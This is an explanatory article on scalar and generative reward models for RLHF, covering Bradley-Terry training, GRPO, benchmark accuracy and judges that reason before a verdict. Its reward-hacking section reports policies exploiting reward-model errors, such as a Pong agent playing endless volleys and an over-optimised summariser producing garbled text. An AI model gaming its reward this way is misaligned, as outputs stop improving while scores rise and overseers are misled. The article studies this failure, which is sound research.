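# Generative and scalar reward models for judging text, images, video and audio

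## What a reward model does and how the scalar kind works

A reward model is a machine-learning model that rates the outputs of another model. Developers use its ratings to pick the best of several outputs, or to train the other model to produce outputs that rate higher. A scalar reward model has an added output layer that computes the rating as a single number. A generative reward model writes its judgement as text, which can be anything from a single word to a page of analysis ending in a verdict. The scalar kind is older and simpler, and much of what researchers know about using reward models to train other models comes from experiments with it.

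Both kinds exist because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. A program can check whether a sum is right, but no such check exists for whether an explanation is clear or a synthetic voice sounds natural. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the approach the field still follows. People can often recognise behaviour they could not specify or demonstrate, so the researchers showed them pairs of short clips, asked which was better, and fitted a model to the answers. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 such comparisons, which took under an hour of human time. The researchers asked for comparisons because people made them more consistently than they gave absolute scores. Fitting comparisons also worked much better than fitting scores on the robot tasks, though neither was consistently better on Atari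 games.

### From preference pairs to a score

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two outputs, and a person's choice between them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI collected these pairs for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. The reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts.

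Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard design. A language model normally ends in a layer that turns its internal state into a probability for every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary. To make a scalar reward model, the builder replaces that layer with a much smaller one. The network processes the prompt and output as one sequence and computes a hidden state for each token, a vector that often has a few thousand entries. Each token's state draws on the tokens before it, so the last state can carry information about the whole exchange. The new layer multiplies each entry of that last vector by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the score, $r$.

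Training needs a link between scores and choices. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, supplies one. With $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the chosen output and $y_r$ for the rejected one, it gives the probability of the person's choice as

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and the Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

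$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the chosen output scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the difference is 0.8, so the model gives the person's choice a probability of $\sigma(0.8)$, or 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Each training step adjusts the weights in the new layer, and usually in the network beneath it, to raise the chosen output's score relative to the rejected one's. The gradient is proportional to the probability the model gave the rejected output, so a pair it already gets right by a wide margin barely changes the weights.

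The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it at 0.37. A score of 1.2 therefore has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point by hand, and shifted their scores so that demonstrations written by the labellers averaged zero.

The formula also involves assumptions about people. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set that leads to it: every output has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias, and the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution. But according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's text, real preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and can form cycles on complex material, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Sun and colleagues argue that the exact curve matters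 less than it seems, because a reward model only has to put outputs in the right order, and an ordinary classifier can learn to do that too. That seems right to me about the curve, but it doesn't solve the problem of cyclic preferences, which have no right order to learn.

### What developers do with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which involves no further training. The policy (the usual name for the model that produces the outputs) generates N outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the developer keeps the output with the highest score.

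In reinforcement learning, the policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an optimizer changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert explains in the chapter *Reinforcement Learning* that the usual set-up also keeps a frozen copy of the policy from before training and subtracts a penalty from the reward as the policy drifts from that copy. KL divergence measures this drift by comparing the probabilities that the two models give to the same outputs.

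A raw score makes a poor training signal, since 1.2 may be excellent on one prompt and dismal on another. The optimizer needs the advantage, meaning how much better an output is than the policy's average. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method of *DeepSeekMath* (2024), gets it by sampling a group of G outputs for the same prompt, 64 in that work, and comparing each one's reward with the rest:

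$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four outputs score 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, the mean is 1.0, the standard deviation is 0.45, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the first two outputs less likely and the last two more likely. Because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, scores of 0.994, 0.998, 1.002 and 1.006 produce the same four values. So when a judge can hardly tell the outputs apart, noise in its scores changes the policy as much as a real difference would. If all the scores are equal, the group provides no training signal.

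A reward model can also label preference pairs in place of human annotators. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on such pairs without running a separate reward model during training. Its loss has the Bradley-Terry form, but it replaces the reward model's score with a measure of how much more likely the policy is than the frozen copy to produce each output. A developer short of human labels can sample several outputs, score them with a reward model, and label a high-scoring output as chosen and a low-scoring one as rejected.

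### Static accuracy

Researchers usually grade a reward model by its static accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the output people preferred in a fixed set of pairs. Perfect accuracy is not a realistic target because people disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of labellers in the training group with 72.4% accuracy, and those of labellers outside it with 69.6%. A reward model therefore predicted one labeller's choice about as well as another labeller's choice did.

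How well a reward model's accuracy predicts its usefulness depends on what it is used for. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model which ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, but can train a worse policy than a less accurate model. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning is also affected by the distances between them. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues (2025) similarly found by experiment that scores on their benchmark were a good guide for best-of-N, but that a high score was necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning. They recommend copying a top-ranked model's training recipe into one's own set-up rather than simply downloading the model.

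### Reward hacking

A fixed set of pairs also doesn't capture the changes in the policy that make training against a reward model risky. As the policy moves away from its starting point, its outputs look less like those in the preference data, and the reward model has to extrapolate (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*). If the reward model scores some odd kind of output too high, the optimizer steers the policy towards producing more of it. In this failure, called reward hacking, the reward goes up because of the reward model's errors while the outputs get no better.

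Christiano and colleagues ran into this problem in the video game Pong. When they collected all their comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless identical volleys. The problem also occurs in language models. OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback* trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and deliberately optimised some of them too strongly for the reward model's score. One post was by a 28-year-old man who wondered if he was too old to take up gymnastics. The over-optimised policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and got worse as it went on.

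Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement of the effect. Human labels in the necessary quantity would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people and called its scores "gold". It labelled 100,000 pairs. On those labels they trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized outputs against these proxies while tracking the gold score. The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

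$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The first is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose its form using data with n up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it at n = 60,000. Bigger proxies and more data gave better gold scores, but proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A KL penalty helped no more than stopping early would have, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. All the proxies were scalar models, so new experiments are needed to find out whether the curves apply to generative judges.

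Overoptimization also occurs with DPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score and found that the reinforcement learning curve also fitted DPO and related methods.

More preference data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the gain over the starting policy that grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. When $\log M$ is the smaller term, doubling this limit requires raising M to roughly the fourth power. The paper tests the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and scalar proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained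 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score. A curve based on $\log M$ without the square root explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the square root. The experiments selected and reweighted stored outputs instead of training a policy, so it remains unclear how closely a full reinforcement learning run would follow the same law.

### How pictures, video and sound get in

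The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't require the outputs to be text, but the network needs an encoder to take in other kinds. A typical image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each into a vector. A further layer maps these vectors into the space that the language model uses for words, so that the picture enters the sequence as extra tokens. Video usually enters as a sample of frames, and sound often as short slices of its frequency spectrum. The scoring then works as before. For example, *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) adds a scoring head to a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images or video) and trains it on preferences spanning text, images and video. The paper uses the scores to train a multimodal chat model and to clean training data. Many image reward models build instead on CLIP, a pair of encoders that match pictures with captions.

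The encoder limits what the reward model can learn. If a video is sampled at one frame per second, a flicker between two sampled frames never reaches the scoring layer, so the model can't learn to penalise it, however many preference pairs it is trained on.

### What a bare number cannot do

A scalar model takes little compute, with one pass through the network per output, and it produces the number that best-of-N and GRPO need. However, it gives no reasons for its scores. If one picture scores 1.2 and another 0.4, the developer cannot tell from the scores whether the second lost because of a malformed hand or because it ignored half the prompt. The lack of reasons also makes shortcuts hard to spot. OpenAI's labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies drifted to the maximum length allowed. Measuring how much of the improvement came from length required a separate comparison.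 When that comparison controlled for length, people's preference for the larger model's summaries over the human-written ones fell from 70% to 65%.

The criteria are also fixed during training, when the model learns whatever mix of qualities the annotators had in mind. A developer who wants legible lettering to count for more than beauty will normally need to collect new pairs and train the model again. The developer can add the new criterion to the prompt, but if the criteria never varied in the training pairs, the model had no chance to learn to follow them.

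A scalar reward model also can't work longer on a hard case. It makes a single pass per output, whether the better output is obvious or the choice depends on one wrong step in a long solution. Running the model again on the same input returns the same score.

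## Scoring with a word instead of a number

The simplest generative reward model writes a single word. The developer shows a language model the prompt, one output and a question about that output, and takes the probability of the answer "yes" as the score. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, built a judge of this kind for mathematics. After each solution they put the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", written $I$ below, and the score was

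$$r(x,y) = p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I)$$

The verdict token is the word that gives the judge's decision, and its probability is more useful than the word itself. If a judge answers "Yes" to ten of sixteen solutions, the words alone leave those ten tied, but "Yes" probabilities of 0.97 and 0.61 rank one solution above another.

Training needs no new output layer, because "Yes" and "No" are already in the vocabulary. Language models learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the token that actually came next. Zhang and colleagues kept that objective and changed the data, so that "Yes" follows every correct solution $y^+$ and "No" every incorrect one $y^-$:

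$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{verdict}} = -\log p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y^+, I) \;-\; \log p_\theta(\text{No} \mid x, y^-, I)$$

The Bradley-Terry loss of a scalar model, $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$, requires only a label for which of two outputs is better, whereas this verdict loss requires a label for each output by itself. In mathematics, a program can produce these labels by comparing each final answer with the known one. Preferences are harder to convert into such labels because a picture that wins one comparison may lose the next, and would then enter the training set once with "yes" and once with "no".

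For preferences, therefore, developers often show the judge both outputs and ask which is better. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, put the pair after a short instruction $c$ that tells the model to return "A" if the first response is better and "B" if the second is. When the first one won, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log p_\theta(\text{A} \mid c, x, y_A, y_B)$$

A judge trained this way cannot score an output on its own, so Wang and colleagues have it compare the output with a reference written by a language model. Language models tend to favour whichever output is in a particular position, so the judge sees the two in both orders, and the score is the average probability that the new output wins. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generative Reward Models* that inverting the Bradley-Terry formula converts such a probability $p$ into a difference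 in reward, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For example, a 0.69 chance of beating the reference becomes a reward 0.8 higher than the reference's.

Like a scalar score, a verdict token on its own is produced in a single pass and comes without reasons. These limits begin to ease only when the judge writes something before its verdict.

### Trained judges and prompted judges

An off-the-shelf language model can answer the same questions without being trained as a judge. This prompted judge is easy to confuse with a trained one because both may use the same prompt and verdict token.

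Training a model to give verdicts can make it much more accurate than prompting alone. Mahan and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open chat model, to pick the better of two responses without writing any reasoning. It agreed with the labels on 52.25% of held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset, where guessing would get 50%. On RewardBench, a benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning pairs, it got 60.60%. They then trained the same model on UltraFeedback's roughly 61,000 pairs, with cross-entropy on the verdict token and still no reasoning. Accuracy rose to between 73% and 74% on UltraFeedback and to 78.9% on RewardBench.

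A large prompted judge can outscore a smaller trained one. Wang and colleagues list prompted GPT-4o at 84.6% on RewardBench, while their plain verdict-token model, with 8 billion parameters, reached 80.0% after training.

Papers don't always separate models trained to give a verdict token from general chat models prompted to act as judges. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the confidence of 26 reward models drops when prompts contain typos or responses change style. Its generative group includes Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, both general chat models with about 70 billion parameters. Most of the scalar models in the same table are far smaller. The results for these two chat models are useful evidence about large prompted judges, but they can't show how verdict-token training affects a model.

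### A verdict token is already a scalar layer

The two architectures look further apart than they are. A language model's output layer stores one vector $u_w$ for every token $w$ in the vocabulary. Multiplying that vector by the last hidden state $h$ gives the token's logit, $u_w \cdot h$. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If "yes" and "no" are the only permitted answers, the total has two terms:

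$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{e^{u_{\text{yes}}\cdot h}}{e^{u_{\text{yes}}\cdot h} + e^{u_{\text{no}}\cdot h}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_{\text{yes}}-u_{\text{no}})\cdot h}} = \sigma\big((u_{\text{yes}}-u_{\text{no}})\cdot h\big)$$

A scalar reward model computes $r = w \cdot h$, with one learned weight for each entry of $h$. Replacing $w$ with $u_{\text{yes}}-u_{\text{no}}$, a vector of the same size, makes the score equal to the log-odds of "yes". For example, logits of 3.1 for "yes" and 2.3 for "no" give a score of 0.8 and a probability of 0.69 for "yes". A pointwise verdict without reasoning is therefore a scalar layer that starts from pretrained weights.

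Real models choose among a whole vocabulary, but the other tokens cancel out of the ratio between P(yes) and P(no), so the log-odds stay exactly the same. The raw probability of "yes" is lower because other tokens take a share, but that share should be tiny after training only on "yes" and "no".

Because $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, probabilities and log-odds rank outputs in the same order, so static accuracy and best-of-N selection give the same results with either. The choice matters for reinforcement learning, which uses the distances between scores. Log-odds of 5 and 7 are two units apart, while the corresponding probabilities, 0.993 and 0.999, are only 0.006 apart.

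*Generative Verifiers* compares its verdict-token judge with a discriminative verifier whose score is the sigmoid of one special vocabulary token's logit. Both judges therefore read their scores off the vocabulary layer, and both are trained on correct and incorrect solutions with a cross-entropy loss. Before any reasoning is added, the generative verifier differs only in the question in its prompt, its use of two token vectors instead of one, and its additional training, by default, on writing correct solutions. Zhang and colleagues rightly object that discriminative verifiers don't use a language model's ability to generate text, but a judge that outputs only a verdict token doesn't use that ability when judging either.

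Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) introduce *RewardDance*, a family of judges for generated images and video. They argue that the Bradley-Terry loss is fundamentally misaligned with the next-token prediction of vision-language models, and that an added scoring layer creates a mismatch with what the model learned in pretraining. Their objection to the loss has no basis in the algebra, and one of their own variants trains a "yes" probability with the same loss. Their objection to the added layer is stronger, but it can only apply to the layer's initial weights, because the layer has the same form as the model's existing output layer.

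### The pairwise version

The same algebra works for "A" and "B". With $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ for the two logits, the cross-entropy loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log\sigma(Z_A - Z_B)$$

which has the Bradley-Terry form, as Wang and colleagues show. There is one real difference underneath. In a scalar model, $r(x,y_A)$ comes from a pass that never included $y_B$. Here both logits come from a single hidden state, computed from both outputs together, so the margin can be any function of the pair.

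A pairwise judge can express preferences that a scalar model cannot, including the cyclic ones that Bradley-Terry rules out, so Mahan and colleagues describe their objective as strictly more general. However, a scalar model's preferences never form a cycle and don't depend on the order in which the two outputs appear. A pairwise judge guarantees neither property, and Wang and colleagues average over both orders to correct for the effect of order.

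Their training recipe contains a further detail that is easier to understand with the loss in this form. They use label smoothing, which means training towards a target of 90% "A" and 10% "B" where the label says "A". The loss then becomes

$$-\log\sigma(Z_A - Z_B) + \epsilon\,(Z_A - Z_B), \qquad \epsilon = 0.1$$

The plain loss keeps falling as the margin widens. With the extra term, the loss is lowest where $\sigma(Z_A - Z_B) = 0.9$, a margin of about 2.2, and rises if the margin gets any wider. Adding the term to a 3-billion-parameter model's loss raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 82.1% to 83.6%. The term acts on the margin and doesn't depend on words, so anyone could add it to a scalar model's loss too.

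### What still differs

The derivation shows most clearly that the two methods differ in their starting weights. A new scalar layer normally starts with random weights, while the vectors for "yes" and "no" already separate contexts where one answer fits from contexts where the other does, as a result of pretraining. The starting weights also affect the network beneath. During training, the correction that reaches $h$ points along the layer's weight vector, so a random layer begins by pushing the hidden states in an arbitrary direction. Pan and colleagues use the term "task shift" for the general problem that fitting a new head can distort the representations a model learned in pretraining and make it perform worse on unfamiliar data.

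The loss can also differ. Pointwise cross-entropy, unlike Bradley-Terry, gives scores a fixed zero point, since log-odds of zero mean the judge gives both verdicts equal probability. A developer needs a fixed zero point to reject every bad candidate instead of keeping the least bad one.

Scalar models can use instructions in the prompt because they read it with the same network as generative judges, although such instructions are often presented as a strength of generative judges. Wu and colleagues' own survey of earlier work lists four scalar models that take task instructions. Instructions are more natural to use with a verdict token, since the model has already learned to answer questions about text it has just read. The builder of a scalar model can also show it both outputs at once by putting the pair into one sequence and training a numerical layer to give the margin.

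### The matched comparison in GRAM

*GRAM* includes one of the cleaner comparisons of scalar and generative reward models on text. Wang and colleagues trained one of each kind from the same base model on the same 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, first with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and then with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. Each model was trained for one pass over the data, at the same learning rate and batch size. Neither kind wrote any reasoning. The scalar model read one response at a time, while the generative model read an instruction and both responses and answered "A" or "B".

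The in-distribution test used held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback. The out-of-distribution tests used RewardBench and HHH-Alignment, a set of pairs about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Test | Scalar, 8B | Generative, 8B | Scalar, 3B | Generative, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback (in-distribution) | 69.3 | 66.8 | 68.3 | 65.3 |
| RewardBench | 74.1 | 80.0 | 72.8 | 78.8 |
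| HHH-Alignment | 76.0 | 80.3 | 76.1 | 77.2 |

The scalar model scored higher on the in-distribution test, while the generative model scored higher on RewardBench, which is out of distribution. The evidence for the RewardBench result is stronger. The in-distribution test has about 1,000 pairs, so each figure has a sampling error of around 1.5 points, and the scalar model's lead of 2.5 or 3 points is suggestive at best. RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs, and the generative model leads by six points at both model sizes. It also leads in all four of the benchmark's categories, with the largest gap in reasoning at 3B, where it got 71.1% and the scalar model got 61.1%.

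On HHH-Alignment, the 3B generative model's overall lead over the scalar model came entirely from honesty, where it scored 78.8% against 70.5%. The scalar model was ahead on harmlessness, 79.8% to 75.5%, and marginally ahead on helpfulness.

Mahan and colleagues ran a similar comparison with different data. After training on UltraFeedback, their Bradley-Terry and verdict-token models did equally well in-distribution, and the verdict-token model did better on RewardBench. They repeated this with UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, code and logic problems. All the models that gave a verdict without reasoning reached about 94% on held-out pairs, but on RewardBench's reasoning category the Bradley-Terry model fell below chance, while the best verdict-token model scored 70.8%. Both papers therefore found that verdict-token models had an advantage out-of-distribution, but Mahan and colleagues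 did not find the in-distribution deficit. The untrained base model scored 76.6% on the same reasoning category when prompted to reason first, so narrow training had hurt the generative judge too.

### Testing the explanation

Wang and colleagues attribute their result to the difficulty of the training task. They argue that the pairwise ranking loss gives a strong signal, and that a capable language model easily overfits when it only has to map one response to a reward. The generative model has to handle an instruction and two responses in the same sequence. These samples are noisier and more varied, and the difficulty pushes the model towards more general solutions.

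Their own algebra contradicts the part about the loss. With two possible answers, both models minimise $-\log\sigma(\text{margin})$, so the signal is equally strong for a given margin. The part about the input is plausible, but a longer, more varied input isn't unique to models that output verdict tokens. If this explanation is right, a scalar layer that reads the same instruction and the same two responses should generalise just as well.

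The scalar model did better on held-out pairs from its own dataset, so "overfitting" is also an odd description. It would be more accurate to say that it learned cues that work within Unified-Feedback but fail elsewhere.

Pan and colleagues' task shift is a rival explanation, and two other models that Wang and colleagues trained help to test it. One is a scalar model with an additional language-modelling loss, which should help to preserve what it learned in pretraining. At 8B this raised RewardBench accuracy from 74.1% to 77.4%, closing more than half of the gap with the generative model, and gave the best in-distribution result of any 8B model in the comparison, 72.7%. At 3B the same change lowered the scalar model's accuracy from 72.8% to 71.2%. In the other model, they froze the base model's features so that training could not distort them. RewardBench accuracy rose by 0.8 points at 8B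 and fell by 2.3 at 3B. Freezing also stops the network from adapting to the task, and in-distribution accuracy fell at both sizes, so this result doesn't clearly refute the task-shift explanation. Still, if distorted features were the main problem, protecting them should have produced a larger and more consistent gain.

A third possible explanation is that the generative model's advantage comes from comparing the responses, and that the two models learned the same things about quality. The generative model is given both responses during testing as well as training. If two solutions differ at one step, comparing them directly makes a problem at that step easier to find than scoring each solution separately.

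A fairly small experiment could settle much of this. It would start with the scalar baseline, then add the instruction, then put both responses into the sequence, and finally set the scoring layer's starting weights to $u_A - u_B$. By the derivation, the final model is practically the generative baseline, so the six-point gap has to close over the course of these changes. Wang and colleagues report results only for the scalar and generative baselines.

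### Five properties under one name

*GRAM* therefore shows that a bundle generalised better. The word "generative" covers at least five choices, and a builder can make each of them separately:

- whether the score comes from a verdict token or from an added numerical layer;
- whether the judge writes a reasoning trace before it scores;
- whether it sees one output or two;
- whether the prompt states the criteria;
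- which objective trains it.

The comparison in *GRAM* changed the verdict token, the input and the instruction at the same time. It kept the form of the objective nearly the same and did not include reasoning.

A judge can be trained on written explanations and still score without writing one first. Wu and colleagues train their main model on explanations, some placed before the verdict and some after it. When they use the model to train an image generator, they choose the verdict-first format to save time. The reward is then the probability the judge gives to "yes" before it writes any explanation.

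Their pointwise variant, trained with Bradley-Terry loss, is hard to classify for a different reason. It has a verdict token and criteria in the prompt, but it judges one image at a time and is trained with a scalar model's objective, plus a small cross-entropy term to help training converge. Wu and colleagues define the reward as the verdict token's probability. If that probability is used directly in the Bradley-Terry formula, two rewards can never differ by more than 1, so the model can never give the annotator's choice a probability above $\sigma(1)$, or about 0.73. This ceiling may partly explain why the cross-entropy term helped. Using the log-odds as the reward would remove the ceiling.

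Critique-out-Loud (Ankner and colleagues, 2024) is the standard example of a hybrid reward model. The model reads a prompt and a response and writes a critique with its ordinary language layer, and a separate reward layer then turns the result into a number. Mahan and colleagues note that it learns from rationales written by a separate, stronger model, and they count the second layer as a drawback compared with their own all-text design. By the algebra above, this drawback is small, because a judge that writes a critique and then answers "Yes" or "No" also ends in a linear layer. The two designs differ only in that layer's starting weights and in the training objective.

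*MM-RLHF* (2025) applies the hybrid design to judging the answers of multimodal models. It trains the critique layer on enhanced versions of human annotators' comments, because training on the original short comments brought no significant improvement. The scoring layer receives these enhanced comments during training but the model's own critiques afterward, so it may come to rely on better critiques than it gets in use.

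The most disputed case is a judge of images and video from Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*. They fine-tuned a vision-language model to answer yes/no questions about fine details, 61 for an image and 64 for a video. Each "yes" counts as 1 and each "no" as 0, and the reward is a weighted sum:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \,\mathbb{1}[A_i = \text{yes}]$$

VisionReward learns its weights by logistic regression on human preference pairs, using the difference between the two outputs' lists of answers. This is equivalent to training a linear score with the Bradley-Terry loss. In effect, VisionReward is a scalar reward model that uses readable answers instead of a hidden state. A developer can see which answers lowered an image's score, which is impossible with an ordinary scalar layer. But each answer counts in full no matter how unsure the model was, so the score loses the confidence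 information that made the "yes" probability useful.

Xu and colleagues classify their model as generative, while Wu and colleagues classify it as regressive, their word for scalar. Both labels are defensible, since "generative" describes how the model produces its answers and "regressive" describes how it combines them.

Surveys also differ on which models count as generative. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, reserve the term "generative reward model" for models that give their reward only as text. They place Critique-out-Loud and the reasoning version of Zhang and colleagues' verifier in an intermediate class, generative models with scalar outputs. Pan and colleagues classify models by their output layer, so they count a model that scores with the probability of "yes" as fully generative. They divide generative models into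 those that yield token probabilities and those that write critiques. The four difficult cases compared below all judge one output at a time.

| Judge | Source of the score | Text written before the score | Objective | Label it has received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' baseline verifier | Logit of a special vocabulary token | None | Cross-entropy on correct and incorrect solutions | Discriminative, in its own paper |
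| Wu and colleagues' pointwise variant | Probability of "yes" | None | Bradley-Terry with a small cross-entropy term | Generative, in its own paper |
| Critique-out-Loud | Added scoring layer | A critique | Bradley-Terry, with training on written critiques | Generative with scalar output (Liu and colleagues); hybrid (Mahan and colleagues) |
| VisionReward | Weighted sum of answers | 61 or 64 yes/no answers | Cross-entropy for the answers, logistic regression on pairs for the weights | Generative, in its own paper; regressive (Wu and colleagues) |

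Researchers also disagree about how to classify the rewards implicit in models trained with DPO, because these rewards involve neither a verdict nor an added layer. Liu and colleagues classify them as discriminative, while Zang and colleagues put them in a third category.

*Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on judging generated images, still sorts earlier visual reward models into regressive and generative. Its generative column includes both RewardDance, whose reward can be a single probability read off before any explanation, and models that write out an analysis first. An average over that column would mix a judge that is nearly a scalar model with judges that work quite differently.

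## Training a judge to reason before it decides

Preference data records which output won, but not why it won. For a judge that only writes a verdict token this doesn't matter, because the label is the token it should have written. A reasoning trace has no such label. With $c$ for everything the judge reads, $t$ for the trace and $v$ for the verdict, the probability of writing both is

$$\pi(t,v\mid c)=\pi(t\mid c)\,\pi(v\mid t,c)$$

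and the data supplies a target only for $v$. Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, therefore treat the trace as a latent variable, meaning something that affects the data without appearing in it. The probability that the judge reaches the right verdict $v^*$ is an average over all the traces it might write:

$$P(v^*\mid c)=\sum_t \pi(t\mid c)\,\pi(v^*\mid t,c)$$

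There are far too many possible reasoning traces to sum over, so a developer has to obtain a few and choose which to encourage. Training methods differ mainly in where those traces come from and what counts as a good one.

Reasoning can help even without such training. When Mahan and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to reason before its verdict, its agreement with the UltraFeedback labels rose from 52.25%, which is close to guessing, to 67.75%. But untrained reasoning seems to add little once a model has learned to judge. Feng and colleagues had Llama 3.2 3B Instruct write its thoughts about each response, then trained an ordinary scalar model to read the response and the thoughts together. On each of three test sets, its accuracy differed by less than a point from that of a scalar model that read the response alone.

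### Copying a stronger model's reasoning

The most direct answer is to borrow the missing labels. A developer asks a stronger model to explain the correct verdict, and the judge learns to reproduce the explanation and the verdict token by token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}=-\sum_k \log\pi(t_k\mid c,t_{<k})-\log\pi(v^*\mid t,c)$$

Every word of the explanation now has a target, so a few thousand examples can teach the judge a lot. But the judge learns to continue text it would not have written itself. Mahan and colleagues trained their 8B judge entirely on GPT-4's reasoning, and it scored 62.6% on UltraFeedback and 70.5% on RewardBench, worse than the same model with prompting alone. When they used GPT-4's reasoning only for the first round and the judge's own for two more, the scores rose to 71.7% and 78.3%.

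Explanations from a model that had been told the right answer caused a similar problem. A judge trained on them did well on held-out pairs from its own dataset but scored lower than the untrained model on RewardBench. The researchers hypothesize that the judge can imitate such explanations on familiar material, but on unfamiliar tasks it drifts back towards its own way of writing, which the training never improved.

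### Learning from its own traces

The Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR, avoids borrowed text. The judge writes its own traces, the developer keeps those that end in the right verdict, and the judge trains on what is left:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{STaR}}=-\sum_{i:\,v_i=v^*}\log\pi(t_i,v_i\mid c)$$

The developer then repeats the cycle with the updated judge. STaR was designed for problems with many possible answers, where a correct answer is fairly good evidence of correct reasoning. A pairwise judge has only two possible answers, so a judge that guesses at random still gets about half its traces through the filter, even if their reasoning is nonsense. The filter also discards every failed trace, so a pair the judge always gets wrong contributes nothing to training.

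DPO makes use of the failures. Mahan and colleagues matched a trace that reached the right verdict, $(t_w,v_w)$, with one for the same pair that reached the wrong verdict, $(t_l,v_l)$, and trained the judge to prefer the success:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(t_w,v_w\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(t_w,v_w\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(t_l,v_l\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(t_l,v_l\mid c)}\right)$$

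Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy of the judge, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss reacts to a change from it.

In one example, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Response A is "Dolphin and shark", while response B lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The prompted judge repeatedly cites B's extra detail and picks B. The DPO-trained judge also notes that A is short, but adds that the user asked for two species and B gives three, and picks A.

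### An early comparison with a scalar model

In 2024, Mahan and colleagues were among the first to compare a scalar model with judges that had the same base model and data but were trained to reason. The results below are percentages for judges trained on UltraFeedback.

| Judge (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | UltraFeedback (in-distribution) | RewardBench (out-of-distribution) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted to reason, no training | 67.8 | 75–78 |
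| Scalar, Bradley-Terry | 73–74 | below 78.9 |
| Verdict token, no reasoning | 73–74 | 78.9 |
| STaR | 67.4 | about 77 |
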